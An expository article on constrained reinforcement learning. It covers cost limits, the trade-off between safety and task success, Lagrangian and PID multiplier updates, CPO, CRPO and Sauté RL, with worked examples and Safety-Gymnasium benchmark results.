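# Trade-offs between safety constraints and task completion in constrained reinforcement learning

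## The problem constrained reinforcement learning sets

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error while keeping some measure of harm below a stated limit. For example, a delivery robot might have to reach its destination without running into people. These two demands conflict. A robot that never moves avoids collisions but makes no deliveries, so a low collision count does not show that a training method works.

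### Agents, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the program that learns, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each time step, the agent receives a state, which describes the current situation (for a wheeled robot, its speed and the distances to nearby objects), and picks an action, such as a force on each wheel. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and returns a number called the reward, which measures how well that step served the task. The agent picks actions according to a policy, which assigns a probability to every available action in each state. Training changes the policy, usually by adjusting the weights of a neural network, so that actions that led to high reward become more likely.

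An episode is one run of the task from a starting state to an end. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses episodes with a fixed length of H steps. The return is the total reward over the episode. Many definitions discount it, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its original value. Chance affects both the environment and the policy, so the same policy earns different returns in different episodes. Training therefore aims for a high expected return, written J_R(π), which is the average over all the episodes a policy π could produce, weighted by their probability.

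### Adding a cost and a limit

The model so far is a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second number at every step, the cost, which measures harm. In the sample code on Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* page, part of the manual for a widely used suite of simulated tasks, each step returns reward and cost as separate values, and the program adds them up into an episode return and an episode cost. Write J_C(π) for the expected episode cost and d for the cost limit, the largest value the designer will accept. The problem is then:

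maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A policy that meets the limit is feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. If there are several kinds of cost, each has its own limit, and a feasible policy must meet them all. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem this way with discounted sums. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use plain sums over episodes of 1,000 steps and set the limit d to 25. Their cost is 1 for each unsafe step and 0 otherwise, so the limit allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, or 2.5 percent of steps.

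The constraint applies to average cost, so a policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 250 in the tenth has J_C = 25 and is feasible. Stricter constraints exist, including rules that must hold at every step with probability 1, but the limit on expected total cost is among the most popular forms.

### Why designers keep cost apart from reward

The obvious alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty for harm from the reward and train on the difference. The example in OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. Put some invented numbers on it. A trip pays 10, a reckless driver completes ten trips with one collision, and a careful driver completes six with none. The reckless driver earns 100 minus the fine and the careful one earns 60, so any fine below 40 makes recklessness the better policy.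 Double the pay per trip and the break-even fine doubles too. To set the fine correctly, the designer would need to know in advance how many trips and collisions each style of driving produces, and those figures only come out of training. In the constrained version the designer picks the acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm moves the fine until the car meets it. (That adjustable fine is the Lagrange multiplier.)

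Ray and colleagues argue more generally that there is no way to check which penalty corresponds to a desired level of safety before running the algorithm. Too small a penalty gives unsafe behaviour, and too severe a one may leave the agent unable to learn anything. They add that a fixed penalty does not address safety while the agent is still learning, even if the final policy is safe. They also argue that safety requirements usually saturate, meaning that past some point, reducing the cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. A threshold captures this, but a penalty does not. Finally, they conjecture that rules about harm should carry over between tasks better than rewards do, since a rule against striking people, for example, applies whatever the robot is building.

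The main objection is that somebody still has to write the cost function. If it omits a kind of harm, the agent can cause that harm and stay within its limit, so constraints may only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from one function to another. Ray and colleagues reply that techniques for learning rewards from human judgements also work for costs. That seems right, though a learned cost can be wrong too. The limit can also be poorly chosen. Spoor and colleagues observe that practitioners often set it arbitrarily, without considering how restrictive it is for the task.

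### What the limit leaves open

The constraint limits harm, but only the objective J_R favours doing the task, and no minimum value of J_R is required. Where standing still incurs zero cost, it is feasible at every limit, including d = 0. A perfect optimiser would not settle on standing still if a better feasible policy existed, but real training runs stop well short of perfect optimisation.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports results for DoggoGoal1, a task in which a four-legged robot has to walk to a series of goals while staying out of hazardous areas, with a cost limit of 25. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that ignores cost, reached an average return of 43.10 at a cost of 57.10. Two constrained algorithms, CPPO-PID and PCPO, finished with zero cost but returns of only 0.13 and 0.14, which means the robot made almost no progress. Constrained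 Policy Optimization (CPO) reached a return of 12.73 at a cost of 12.40. All three constrained policies are feasible because they stay within the cost limit, but those from CPPO-PID and PCPO are over-conservative, since CPO met the same limit with roughly ninety times the return.

Researchers must choose how to rank such results. Ray and colleagues place every agent that meets the constraint above every agent that fails it, so the nearly motionless robot ranks above one that reaches goals throughout the episode at a cost of 26. This makes sense if the limit of 25 is a true safety requirement, but much less sense if it is a convention.

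### Harm during training and harm afterwards

An agent that learns by trial and error will try some harmful actions. OpenAI's example is a factory robot arm that doesn't yet know what to do at the start of training, so it flails at random and could hit somebody working nearby. Most training happens in simulators, where this hurts nobody, but on real hardware every safety violation matters, including those that happen before the agent has learned a good policy.

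Ray and colleagues therefore measure both the current policy's average cost per episode, which at the end of training describes the finished policy, and the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs since training began divided by the number of steps taken. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25 per episode, a run meets the limit on average throughout training if its cost rate is at most 0.025. This still allows considerable harm, since they trained their simpler robots for 10 million steps, and a run with a cost rate of exactly 0.025 would contain 250,000 unsafe steps. The cost rate can also hide instability, as they acknowledge, because a run that swings between very safe and very unsafe phases can have the same rate as a steady one.

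A policy may end up nearly harmless after a training run full of collisions. Some unsafe events during training are almost unavoidable with the standard algorithms, which have no memory of past experience or model of the environment and so must keep running into such events to learn about them. Most published comparisons concern the end of training. Spoor and colleagues, for instance, average return and cost over the last 5 percent of each run.

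### The standard test tasks

Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* remains the usual reference for the formalism. In 2017 Joshua Achiam and colleagues published Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Ji and colleagues describe as the first general-purpose policy search algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning that is guaranteed to nearly meet the constraint at each update. In 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with separate rewards and costs. The software linking Safety Gym to its physics simulator received no updates after 2021, and in 2023 Ji and colleagues, mostly at Peking University, released Safety-Gymnasium as a successor with more robots and tasks.

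A task's name gives the robot, the job and the difficulty. In PointGoal1, a robot called Point does the Goal job at level 1. Point moves on a flat plane and has one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. In the Goal, Button and Push tasks, level 0 has no hazards and level 2 has more than level 1. Spoor and colleagues use four Point tasks at level 1 and four velocity tasks, in which simulated walking bodies called Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant have to run.

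| Task | What earns reward | What incurs cost |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | Moving closer to the goal; a bonus for each goal reached | Entering any of 8 hazard areas |
| PointButton1 | Moving closer to the highlighted button; a bonus for each correct press | Entering any of 4 hazard areas, touching any of 4 moving objects ("gremlins"), pressing a wrong button |
| PointPush1 | Moving closer to a box and moving the box closer to the goal; a bonus when the box arrives | Entering either of 2 hazard areas |
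| PointCircle1 | Moving fast along a circle | Crossing walls that cut off part of the circle |
| Velocity tasks | Moving forward, with more reward for more speed | Exceeding a speed limit |

Some details of the tasks affect how to read results. The hazards in PointGoal1 are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through, and doing so affects only the cost. There is also one fragile vase, which the robot may knock over without adding to the cost. PointPush1 has a pillar that Ray and colleagues also left out of the cost. For PointButton1, Safety-Gymnasium's *Button* page lists four buttons in addition to the hazards and gremlins. The gremlins move, so the robot has to keep out of their path.

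Circle has an explicit reward formula. For a robot at position (x, y) with velocity v, and a circle of radius r around the origin, the reward is

v · (−y, x) / (1 + |√(x² + y²) − r|).

The reward's numerator is large when the robot moves fast around the centre, and its denominator grows as the robot strays from the circle. The cost is 1 whenever the robot is beyond the walls, where |x| exceeds a set bound. Without the constraint, the most rewarding path is the circle, but part of it lies beyond the walls, so the robot must leave the circle and give up some reward to stay safe. The conflict is more direct in the velocity tasks, where speed earns the reward but incurs the cost above the limit.

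Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium measure cost slightly differently. The Safety Gym benchmark tasks record a cost of 0 or 1 at each step. Ji and colleagues thought this lost information. They argue that hitting a vase harder should incur a higher cost, and that costs from different objects should add up when they occur together. A total cost of 25 in Safety-Gymnasium therefore doesn't always mean 25 unsafe steps.

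### Return and success rate

Reaching a goal in PointGoal1 does not end the episode. A new goal appears somewhere else, the rest of the layout stays put, and the robot carries on until step 1,000. The return therefore mixes a count of goals with credit for partial progress. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page gives the progress part as

r_t = (D_last − D_now) β,

where D_last and D_now are the distances to the goal before and after the step and β is a scaling factor. Summed over one approach, the intermediate distances cancel and leave β times the total distance gained, whatever route the robot took. A detour around a hazard thus loses nothing directly. It takes time, and the robot reaches fewer goals before the episode runs out. The same sum means that a robot which drives up to the edge of its first goal and stops there collects nearly all the progress reward for that approach without having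 reached anything.

An average return does not determine the success rate, which is the share of episodes in which the agent completes the stated task. Suppose one policy reaches ten goals in half its episodes and none in the rest, while another reaches five in every episode. Their average returns are about equal, but if success means reaching at least one goal, their success rates are 50 and 100 percent. Very low returns are easier to interpret. In tests by Ji and colleagues on CarButton1, the Button task with a two-wheeled robot, CPPO-PID ended with an average return of −1.70 at a cost of 10.03. The policy is feasible, but on balance it moved away from the buttons it was supposed to press.

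Circle and the velocity tasks have no point at which they are complete, so return is the only measure of performance. They can show how much a limit reduces reward, but not how often an agent fails to complete a task.

### Three ways an episode can end

For a task with a goal to reach and a safety rule to keep, every episode falls into exactly one of three classes:

- Success: the agent reaches the goal and never breaks the rule.
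- Violation: the agent breaks the rule at some point, whether or not it also reaches the goal.
- Safe non-completion: the agent breaks no rule and does not reach the goal before time runs out.

The three shares add up to 100 percent, so the violation rate alone doesn't show how the remainder splits between the other two. A policy that violates constraints in 5 percent of episodes might succeed in 90 percent of episodes or in none.

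A CMDP's cost limit does not determine any of the three either. A PointGoal1 policy that spends 20 steps inside hazards in every episode meets a limit of 25, but its violation rate is 100 percent if the rule is "never enter a hazard". A robot that starts outside the hazards and never moves meets the same limit with no violations, and all of its episodes are safe non-completions. To tell these policies apart, designers must state what counts as finishing and what counts as a violation. They can write both as a single requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for sequences of events.

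## What a safety limit costs in task success

Tightening a cost limit can only remove policies from the feasible set, so the best achievable return either falls or stays the same. The trade-off curve shows this change by plotting R*(d), the highest expected return of any policy that satisfies the limit d, against d. The curve is a property of the task and does not depend on the training method. Training can produce a policy below the curve, but no policy lies above it.

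### The crossing example

The curve is easy to compute for a small invented task. A robot must cross a busy yard before a deadline, and a collision ends the episode. It can wait at the edge, detour around the traffic, or cut through it.

| Route | Success | Collision | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Detour | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Shortcut | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

If the reward is 1 for arriving and the cost is 1 for colliding, the expected return is the success rate and the expected cost is the violation rate. The expected cost equals the violation rate only because the first collision ends the episode. In general, as Wachi and colleagues note, the probability of entering at least one unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe states visited, and it can be much smaller.

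If the limit is 0.10, the shortcut exceeds it, while the detour uses only half of it. The robot succeeds more often than it would by always taking the detour if it chooses its route at random at the start of each episode. If it takes the shortcut with probability p and the detour otherwise, its collision rate is 0.05 + 0.35p, which reaches 0.10 at p = 1/7. Its success rate is then 0.50 + 0.10/7, or about 51 percent. At a limit of 0.02, even the detour is too dangerous to take every time. The robot's best option is to take it in 40 percent of episodes and wait in the rest, which gives a success rate of 20 percent.

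| Limit | Best policy | Success | Collision | Safe non-completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always wait | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.02 | Detour 40%, wait 60% | 20% | 2% | 78% |
| 0.05 | Always detour | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| 0.10 | Detour 6/7, shortcut 1/7 | 51.4% | 10% | 38.6% |
| 0.40 or more | Always shortcut | 60% | 40% | 0% |

Lowering the limit from 0.40 to 0.05 prevents 35 collisions per hundred episodes but also loses 10 successes. Lowering it further to 0.02 prevents only 3 more collisions and loses 30 more successes. Under the optimal policy for that limit, the robot neither crosses nor collides in 78 percent of episodes. A high rate of safe non-completion therefore doesn't show that a policy is over-conservative.

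### Why the curve is concave

The curve in the example rises steeply, then more gently, and then levels off. If policies can randomise, every trade-off curve is concave like this one, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never passes above the curve. Each equal tightening of the limit therefore reduces return by at least as much as the one before.

The proof uses the same coin toss as the robot example. If π₁ and π₂ are the best policies at limits d₁ and d₂, an agent can toss a biased coin before each episode and follow π₁ with probability μ and π₂ otherwise. The expected cost of this mixture is at most μd₁ + (1 − μ)d₂, and its expected return is μR*(d₁) + (1 − μ)R*(d₂). The best policy at the limit μd₁ + (1 − μ)d₂ must do at least as well as the mixture, so the curve lies on or above the straight line joining its points at d₁ and d₂.

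A single policy that sets action probabilities in each state can match the expected return and cost of tossing a coin at the start to choose between two policies. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) use the occupation measure, which records the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. Expected return and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares. Averaging the occupation measures of two policies gives the occupation measure of a third, so the third policy has the same expected return and cost as the mixture.

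Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, study models with a final state that the process never leaves, such as the end of an episode. They prove that, under mild conditions, some mixture of at most J + 1 deterministic policies is optimal when there are J constraints. With one constraint, two policies are enough, as in the crossing example.

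Without randomisation, the curve would rise in steps. The robot's success rate would be 0 for limits below 0.05, then 50 percent up to 0.40, then 60 percent.

### The multiplier as slope

The Lagrangian combines return and cost into one objective:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

For a fixed multiplier λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the best policy has the highest J_R − λJ_C. Waiting scores 0, the detour 0.50 − 0.05λ and the shortcut 0.60 − 0.40λ. The shortcut is best when λ is below 0.10/0.35, or about 0.29. The detour is best between 0.29 and 10, and waiting is best above 10.

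These thresholds are the slopes of the trade-off curve. Between limits of 0 and 0.05 the success rate climbs by 0.50, a slope of 10, and between 0.05 and 0.40 it climbs by 0.10, a slope of about 0.29. To see why they match, draw the policies as points, with cost across and return upwards. Policies with the same score J_R − λJ_C lie on a line of slope λ, and maximising the score means raising that line until it just touches the curve. If it touches at limit d, then λ is the optimal multiplier λ* for that limit, and the whole curve lies on or below the line:

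R*(d′) ≤ R*(d) + λ*(d′ − d) for every other limit d′.

In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel derive this inequality for constrained problems in general and show that λ* equals the slope wherever the curve has one. At a corner, λ* can be any value between the slopes on either side. The curve has a corner at a limit of exactly 0.05, so every multiplier from 0.29 to 10 is optimal there.

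The multiplier can therefore be read as the number of successes lost for each additional collision prevented. At a limit of 0.02, preventing one more collision per hundred episodes reduces successes by 10, while at 0.10 it reduces them by about 0.29. Spoor and colleagues interpret the slopes of their measured curves in the same way.

The optimal multiplier does not always determine the optimal policy. At a limit of 0.10 the optimal multiplier is 2/7, and the detour, the shortcut and every mixture of them score about 0.486. A robot trained on that score could settle on the shortcut and collide in 40 percent of episodes. With a slightly higher multiplier it would always take the detour, and with a slightly lower one it would always take the shortcut, so no fixed multiplier makes the one-in-seven mixture the only best policy.

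In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues prove that every optimal policy maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, but that other policies may maximise it too. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region. Each requirement has its own multiplier, and both multipliers equal 1 at the optimum. The agent then earns the same reward everywhere, so every policy maximises the Lagrangian, including those that never visit one of the two required regions.

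### Slater's condition and the zero duality gap

For a given multiplier λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of L(π, λ) over all policies. A feasible policy has J_C − d ≤ 0, so its value of L(π, λ) is at least its return. D(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the best feasible return, R*(d). The dual problem is to find the multiplier that gives the lowest bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and R*(d).

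At a limit of 0.10, the crossing example gives D(0) = 0.60, D(1) = 0.55 and D(10) = 1.00. The minimum of D is about 0.514, at λ = 2/7. This equals the success rate of the best mixture, so the gap is zero. If the robot had to take the same route in every episode, then at a limit of 0.02 it could only wait, with a success rate of 0, but the lowest bound would still be 0.20. The gap would then be 0.20, and solving the dual problem would give a success rate that no permitted policy could achieve.

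Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero whenever rewards and costs are bounded, policies may use any probability distribution over actions, and Slater's condition holds. Slater's condition requires some policy to keep every cost strictly below its limit, which for a single limit means J_C(π) < d. Expected return is not a concave function of the policy, so the proof uses the concavity of the trade-off curve instead. Altman had earlier used linear programming to show that there is no gap for a class of CMDPs, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*.

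The Lagrangian is useful in practice because, for a fixed λ, maximising it is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc, where r and c are the reward and cost at each step. The only extra work is finding one λ per limit by minimising the convex function D.

In many tasks a harmless waiting policy supplies the Slater condition at any limit above zero, and the room to spare is d itself. That margin also restricts how large the multiplier can be. Since the gap is zero, R*(d) = D(λ*), and D(λ*) is at least the waiting policy's return plus λ*d. So

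λ* ≤ (R*(d) − return from waiting) / d.

For the robot at a limit of 0.02, this gives 0.20/0.02 = 10, the true value. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses a cruder general form, H/ξ, for episodes of H steps and a margin of ξ. As the limit approaches zero, so does the margin, and the bound becomes useless. The duality gap may still be zero without a positive margin. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) proves strong duality (a zero gap) for a class of long-running tasks without Slater's condition, and requires the condition only to bound the multiplier.

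Waiting is not always harmless. A car that stops in a traffic lane may cause a crash, and in PointButton1 a moving gremlin could run into a stationary robot. Where waiting is harmless, a policy can always meet the limit, but it may still rarely complete the task. If the crossing example had no detour and the limit stayed at 0.02, the best policy would take the shortcut in 5 percent of episodes and succeed in only 3 percent, even though Slater's condition holds and the duality gap is zero.

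### What the theorem promises a neural network

The theorem allows every possible policy, while a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues cover this case with a second theorem. Suppose that for any policy, some setting of the network's weights matches its action probabilities in every state to within a total error of ε. Then the optimal value of the network's dual problem falls short of the true optimum by at most

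(B₀ + λB) ε / (1 − γ),

where B₀ bounds the size of the reward, B that of the cost, and γ is the discount factor. The λ here is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. With γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the error by 100. The multiplier matters as well. In the crossing example, with B₀ = B = 1 and a small enough ε, the factor in brackets is about 1.3 at a limit of 0.10 and 11 at 0.02. The guarantee is weakest where the limit is most expensive.

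Common networks may not meet the theorem's assumption. As Paternain and colleagues acknowledge, most output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. For example, a policy that draws steering angles from a bell curve cannot choose hard left one seventh of the time and hard right the rest without also choosing angles in between. If a network cannot represent such mixtures, its trade-off curve may have dents that no fixed penalty can reach.

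Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, illustrate such a failure with the problem of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below a limit between 0 and 1. Penalising sin x with a weight below 1 leads to x = π/2, which breaks the limit. A weight above 1 leads to x = 0, which gives up far more of the objective than the limit requires. No weight produces the solution, which lies between these two points.

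The convergence result also assumes that for every multiplier, the training algorithm finds a policy whose score is within some δ of the best. If training gets stuck on waiting when a better policy exists, δ is large and the result guarantees very little. Paternain and colleagues tested this in a grid world where the short route to the goal crosses an unsafe bridge and the long route crosses a safe one. The agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 percent probability. When they computed the best policy exactly for each multiplier, the gap effectively vanished. When they took a single learning step per multiplier, the gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned to use the safe bridge. When the policy had to behave the same way throughout each large block of the grid, the agent could not learn to reach the goal.

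In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that when a method updates the policy and multiplier together, the usual convergence results apply to a policy drawn at random from all those produced during training. Any one of these policies, including the last, may break the limit by a wide margin. They prove that the final policy itself converges for problems with finitely many states and actions, and for policies built from fixed features, but their proofs do not cover deep networks.

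The theorem also assumes one fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a problem where the designer knows a transition probability only to within a range and wants the limit to hold for every value in that range. The duality gap in this problem is positive, and it disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

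### When a limit costs nothing

A limit does not reduce return if the policy with the highest return already meets it. In the crossing example, the robot can take the shortcut every time at any limit of 0.40 or more. If the best policy's cost is strictly below the limit, the constraint is slack and the optimal multiplier is zero.

This can happen at strict limits too, if a collision would prevent success. Every episode ends in success, a collision or a timeout, so avoiding a collision helps the robot succeed unless it runs out of time instead. The detour has 35 fewer collisions per hundred episodes than the shortcut but 45 more timeouts, so it succeeds less often. If the deadline were long enough that the detour never timed out, and its collision rate stayed at 0.05, it would succeed in 95 percent of episodes and be the better route even with no safety limit. A limit of 0.05 or more would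 then not reduce success, but a limit of 0.02 would still cut it to 38 percent, because the robot would have to wait in most episodes.

In PointGoal1 the hazards do not stop the robot, so a policy can drive straight through them and keep reaching goals. Return alone gives it no reason to go around them, so a strict limit is more likely to reduce the number of goals it reaches. If success also requires an episode without violations, driving through a hazard makes the episode a failure, just as a collision does in the crossing example.

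## How training methods balance reward against cost

The trade-off curve shows the best return possible at each limit, but a training run starts from a random policy and works from noisy estimates of reward and cost. The final policy's cost may be above the limit or needlessly far below it, or its return may be lower than another policy could achieve at the same cost. Rules for adjusting the multiplier mainly affect the final cost. Changes to how the policy learns can also raise the return at a given cost.

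### Gradient updates of the multiplier

The most common method trains the policy on reward minus λ times cost, and adjusts the multiplier after each batch of episodes:

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + η (J_C(π_k) − d)).

Here π_k is the current policy and η is a step size. The multiplier rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it. Apart from the floor at zero, the multiplier equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past excesses. Engineers call this integral control. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the method's slow reactions and tendency to oscillate to integral control.

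The table illustrates the delay over a few updates with invented costs. The cost limit is 25, the multiplier starts at 0, and η is 0.035, the value that Spoor and colleagues use. The last column applies the PID rule, explained below, to the same costs.

| Update | Average episode cost | Multiplier, gradient rule | Multiplier, PID rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1.23 | 2.98 |
| 2 | 45 | 1.93 | 2.93 |
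| 3 | 30 | 2.10 | 2.35 |
| 4 | 20 | 1.93 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.40 | 0.65 |

Under the gradient rule, the multiplier keeps rising until the cost drops below the limit. The multiplier is still higher after the fifth update than after the first, although the cost has fallen from 60 to 10. The policy therefore tends to violate the limit early on, when the penalty is small and the cost is high, and to be too cautious later. As the multiplier falls, the cost can rise again and restart the cycle.

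A policy can also take longer to lose caution than to gain it. Cost cannot fall below zero, so one update lowers the multiplier by at most ηd, which is 0.875 at a cost limit d of 25 and 0.35 at a limit of 10. At a limit of 10, a single batch with an average cost of 100 raises the multiplier by 3.15, and reversing that takes at least nine updates.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, found that the multiplier that penalises cost could be too low or too high. They trained a four-legged robot on a task like PointCircle1, using gradient updates to adjust the multiplier. The cost stayed near the limit until the robot learned to run, at around iteration 350, then spiked because the multiplier could not rise fast enough. In simpler tasks, starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the cost within the limit but could greatly reduce the return. When they fixed the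 multiplier for the four-legged robot, a value of 1 led to very high costs, and a value of 5 produced robots that never learned to earn any reward.

### PID updates

Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a standard technique for thermostats and motors, adds two terms to the accumulated excess. Adam Stooke and colleagues applied it to the multiplier in 2020. In the form that Spoor and colleagues give,

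λ_k = max(0, K_P ξ_k + K_I I_k + K_D ∂_k),

where ξ_k is the current excess J_C(π_k) − d, I_k is the accumulated excess (never below zero), and ∂_k is the rise in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the three gains K_P, K_I and K_D.

The proportional term responds to the current excess, so it shrinks as soon as the cost starts to fall. The derivative term adds to the penalty while the cost is rising, so it can act before the cost reaches the limit. The example in the table uses K_P = 0.05, K_I = 0.035 and no derivative term. Its multiplier starts high and drops to 0.65 by the fifth update, less than half the value under the gradient rule.

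This damping depends on the gains. If they are too small, the multiplier rises too slowly and the cost stays above the limit. If they are too large, one noisy cost estimate can produce a heavy penalty. Zhang and colleagues report that gains that work on one task rarely transfer to another.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

CPO does not carry a multiplier over from one update to the next. At each update it looks for the best new policy close to the current one, and it predicts the new policy's return and cost from episodes it has already collected. The prediction uses advantages. The reward advantage of an action is the extra future reward it brings compared with the current policy's average in that state, and the cost advantage is the same for cost. CPO solves

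maximise E[A_R] subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, π_k) ≤ δ.

A_R and A_C are the reward and cost advantages, averaged over the states the current policy visits and the actions the new policy would choose. D measures how much the action probabilities change. The bound on D defines the trust region, within which the predictions should be reasonably accurate. For a neural network, CPO replaces the reward and cost terms with linear approximations, solves the simplified problem, and then shortens the step if the sampled data indicate that it would violate a constraint.

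If no policy in the trust region appears to meet the cost limit, CPO takes a recovery step that reduces cost without regard to reward. Frequent recovery steps may therefore undo much of what the policy has learned about the task.

Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. This is a weak guarantee at common settings. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted overshoot is 1,400 times ε. In their experiments CPO did much better than that. On two tasks with a simple point robot, its cost followed the limit almost exactly, while gradient updates often overcorrected or undercorrected. Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin by charging the agent for the estimated probability of entering an unsafe state soon. The margin removed most of the remaining overshoot.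 CPO can still err towards caution, as on DoggoGoal1, where it used only half of its cost budget.

### Switching between reward and cost

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) uses no Lagrange multiplier. The method, constraint-rectified policy optimization, estimates the current policy's costs before each update. If every cost is within its limit plus a small tolerance, the update increases reward. Otherwise, it reduces one of the costs that are too high. Updates can go back to increasing reward as soon as the estimated costs are all within that range, without waiting for a penalty from earlier violations to shrink.

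The tolerance is designed to allow small violations. With a cost limit of 25 and a tolerance of 0.5, a policy with a cost of 25.4 still receives reward updates. Cost updates favour satisfying the constraint because they ignore reward. Near the limit, training alternates between reward updates and cost updates.

Xu and colleagues prove that with CRPO, both the shortfall in return and the excess cost shrink in proportion to 1/√T after T updates, for small problems with a table of states and for a simple type of neural network. For the network, an earlier gradient-based method had a proven rate of only 1/T^(1/4) for excess cost. Halving the bound on the excess therefore takes four times as many updates with CRPO and sixteen times as many with the earlier method. The guarantee covers a policy drawn at random from those that received a reward update. These policies all had an estimated cost within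 the tolerance, so the draw excludes any that clearly broke the limit.

Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two small control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm, each with two cost limits. Over ten runs, CRPO brought its costs below the limits faster than gradient updates did and then kept them close to the limits. Gradient updates also ended within the limits, but with lower returns and less stable costs, even though Xu and colleagues had tuned the step size. These problems are much simpler than the Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

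### Remaining budget as part of the state

A policy trained with any of these methods usually cannot observe how much cost it has incurred in the current episode. It acts the same way in a given state whether it has used 2 or 24 units of a budget of 25. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at the limit and changes at each step according to

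z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t) / γ_c, with z_0 = d,

where c_t is the cost at that step and γ_c is the discount factor for cost. Without discounting, z is the limit minus the cost so far. While z is at least zero, the agent receives its normal reward. Once z is negative, it receives a fixed penalty n at every step.

The result is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem that any standard algorithm can train on. The constraint is also stricter than a limit on average cost, because the budget applies to every episode. An agent can learn to take risks early and become careful as the remaining budget z approaches zero. If training episodes start with different budgets, a single policy can learn to handle a range of limits.

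The strict guarantee requires an infinite penalty, which Sootla and colleagues approximate with a large finite one. After the budget runs out, the agent receives this penalty whatever it does, so nothing discourages further harm in that episode. Before then, a severe penalty may make the agent avoid the task.

Both kinds of error appear in the results that *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports for HASARD, a benchmark of six tasks at three difficulty levels in which agents act from first-person images. The Sauté version of PPO met the average cost budget in only 7 of the 18 settings. On the easiest level of Precipice Plunge, its average cost was 424 against a budget of 50. On the middle level of Remedy Rush, it met the budget of 5 but earned a reward of 3.7, while another method earned 31.9 within the same budget. Sauté PPO did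 better on five simulated running tasks. It met the budget in all of them, though its return was lower than that of gradient updates in four.

### How the multiplier rules compare on eight tasks

Spoor and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of multiplier rules. On each of eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. The resulting returns and costs trace an empirical frontier, the trade-off that training reaches in practice. They then compared three rules at two cost limits per task: gradient updates, PID updates, and the fixed multiplier whose cost on the frontier was closest to the limit. They ran each configuration with ten random seeds, for a total of 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

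The table gives return / cost, averaged over the seeds. Bold marks the highest return among the rules that met the limit on average.

| Task | Limit | Fixed | Gradient | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 10 | **43.42 / 3.91** | 42.43 / 9.61 | 41.30 / 4.10 |
| PointCircle1 | 25 | 45.16 / 4.75 | 41.80 / 19.94 | **46.10 / 23.37** |
| PointGoal1 | 10 | 5.80 / 8.49 | **6.62 / 9.06** | 22.34 / 27.47 |
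| PointGoal1 | 25 | 23.80 / 25.48 | 22.83 / 25.52 | 24.73 / 30.84 |
| PointButton1 | 10 | 0.28 / 11.39 | **0.47 / 7.78** | 3.83 / 15.56 |
| PointButton1 | 25 | 3.79 / 14.11 | 5.59 / 26.73 | **5.41 / 24.85** |
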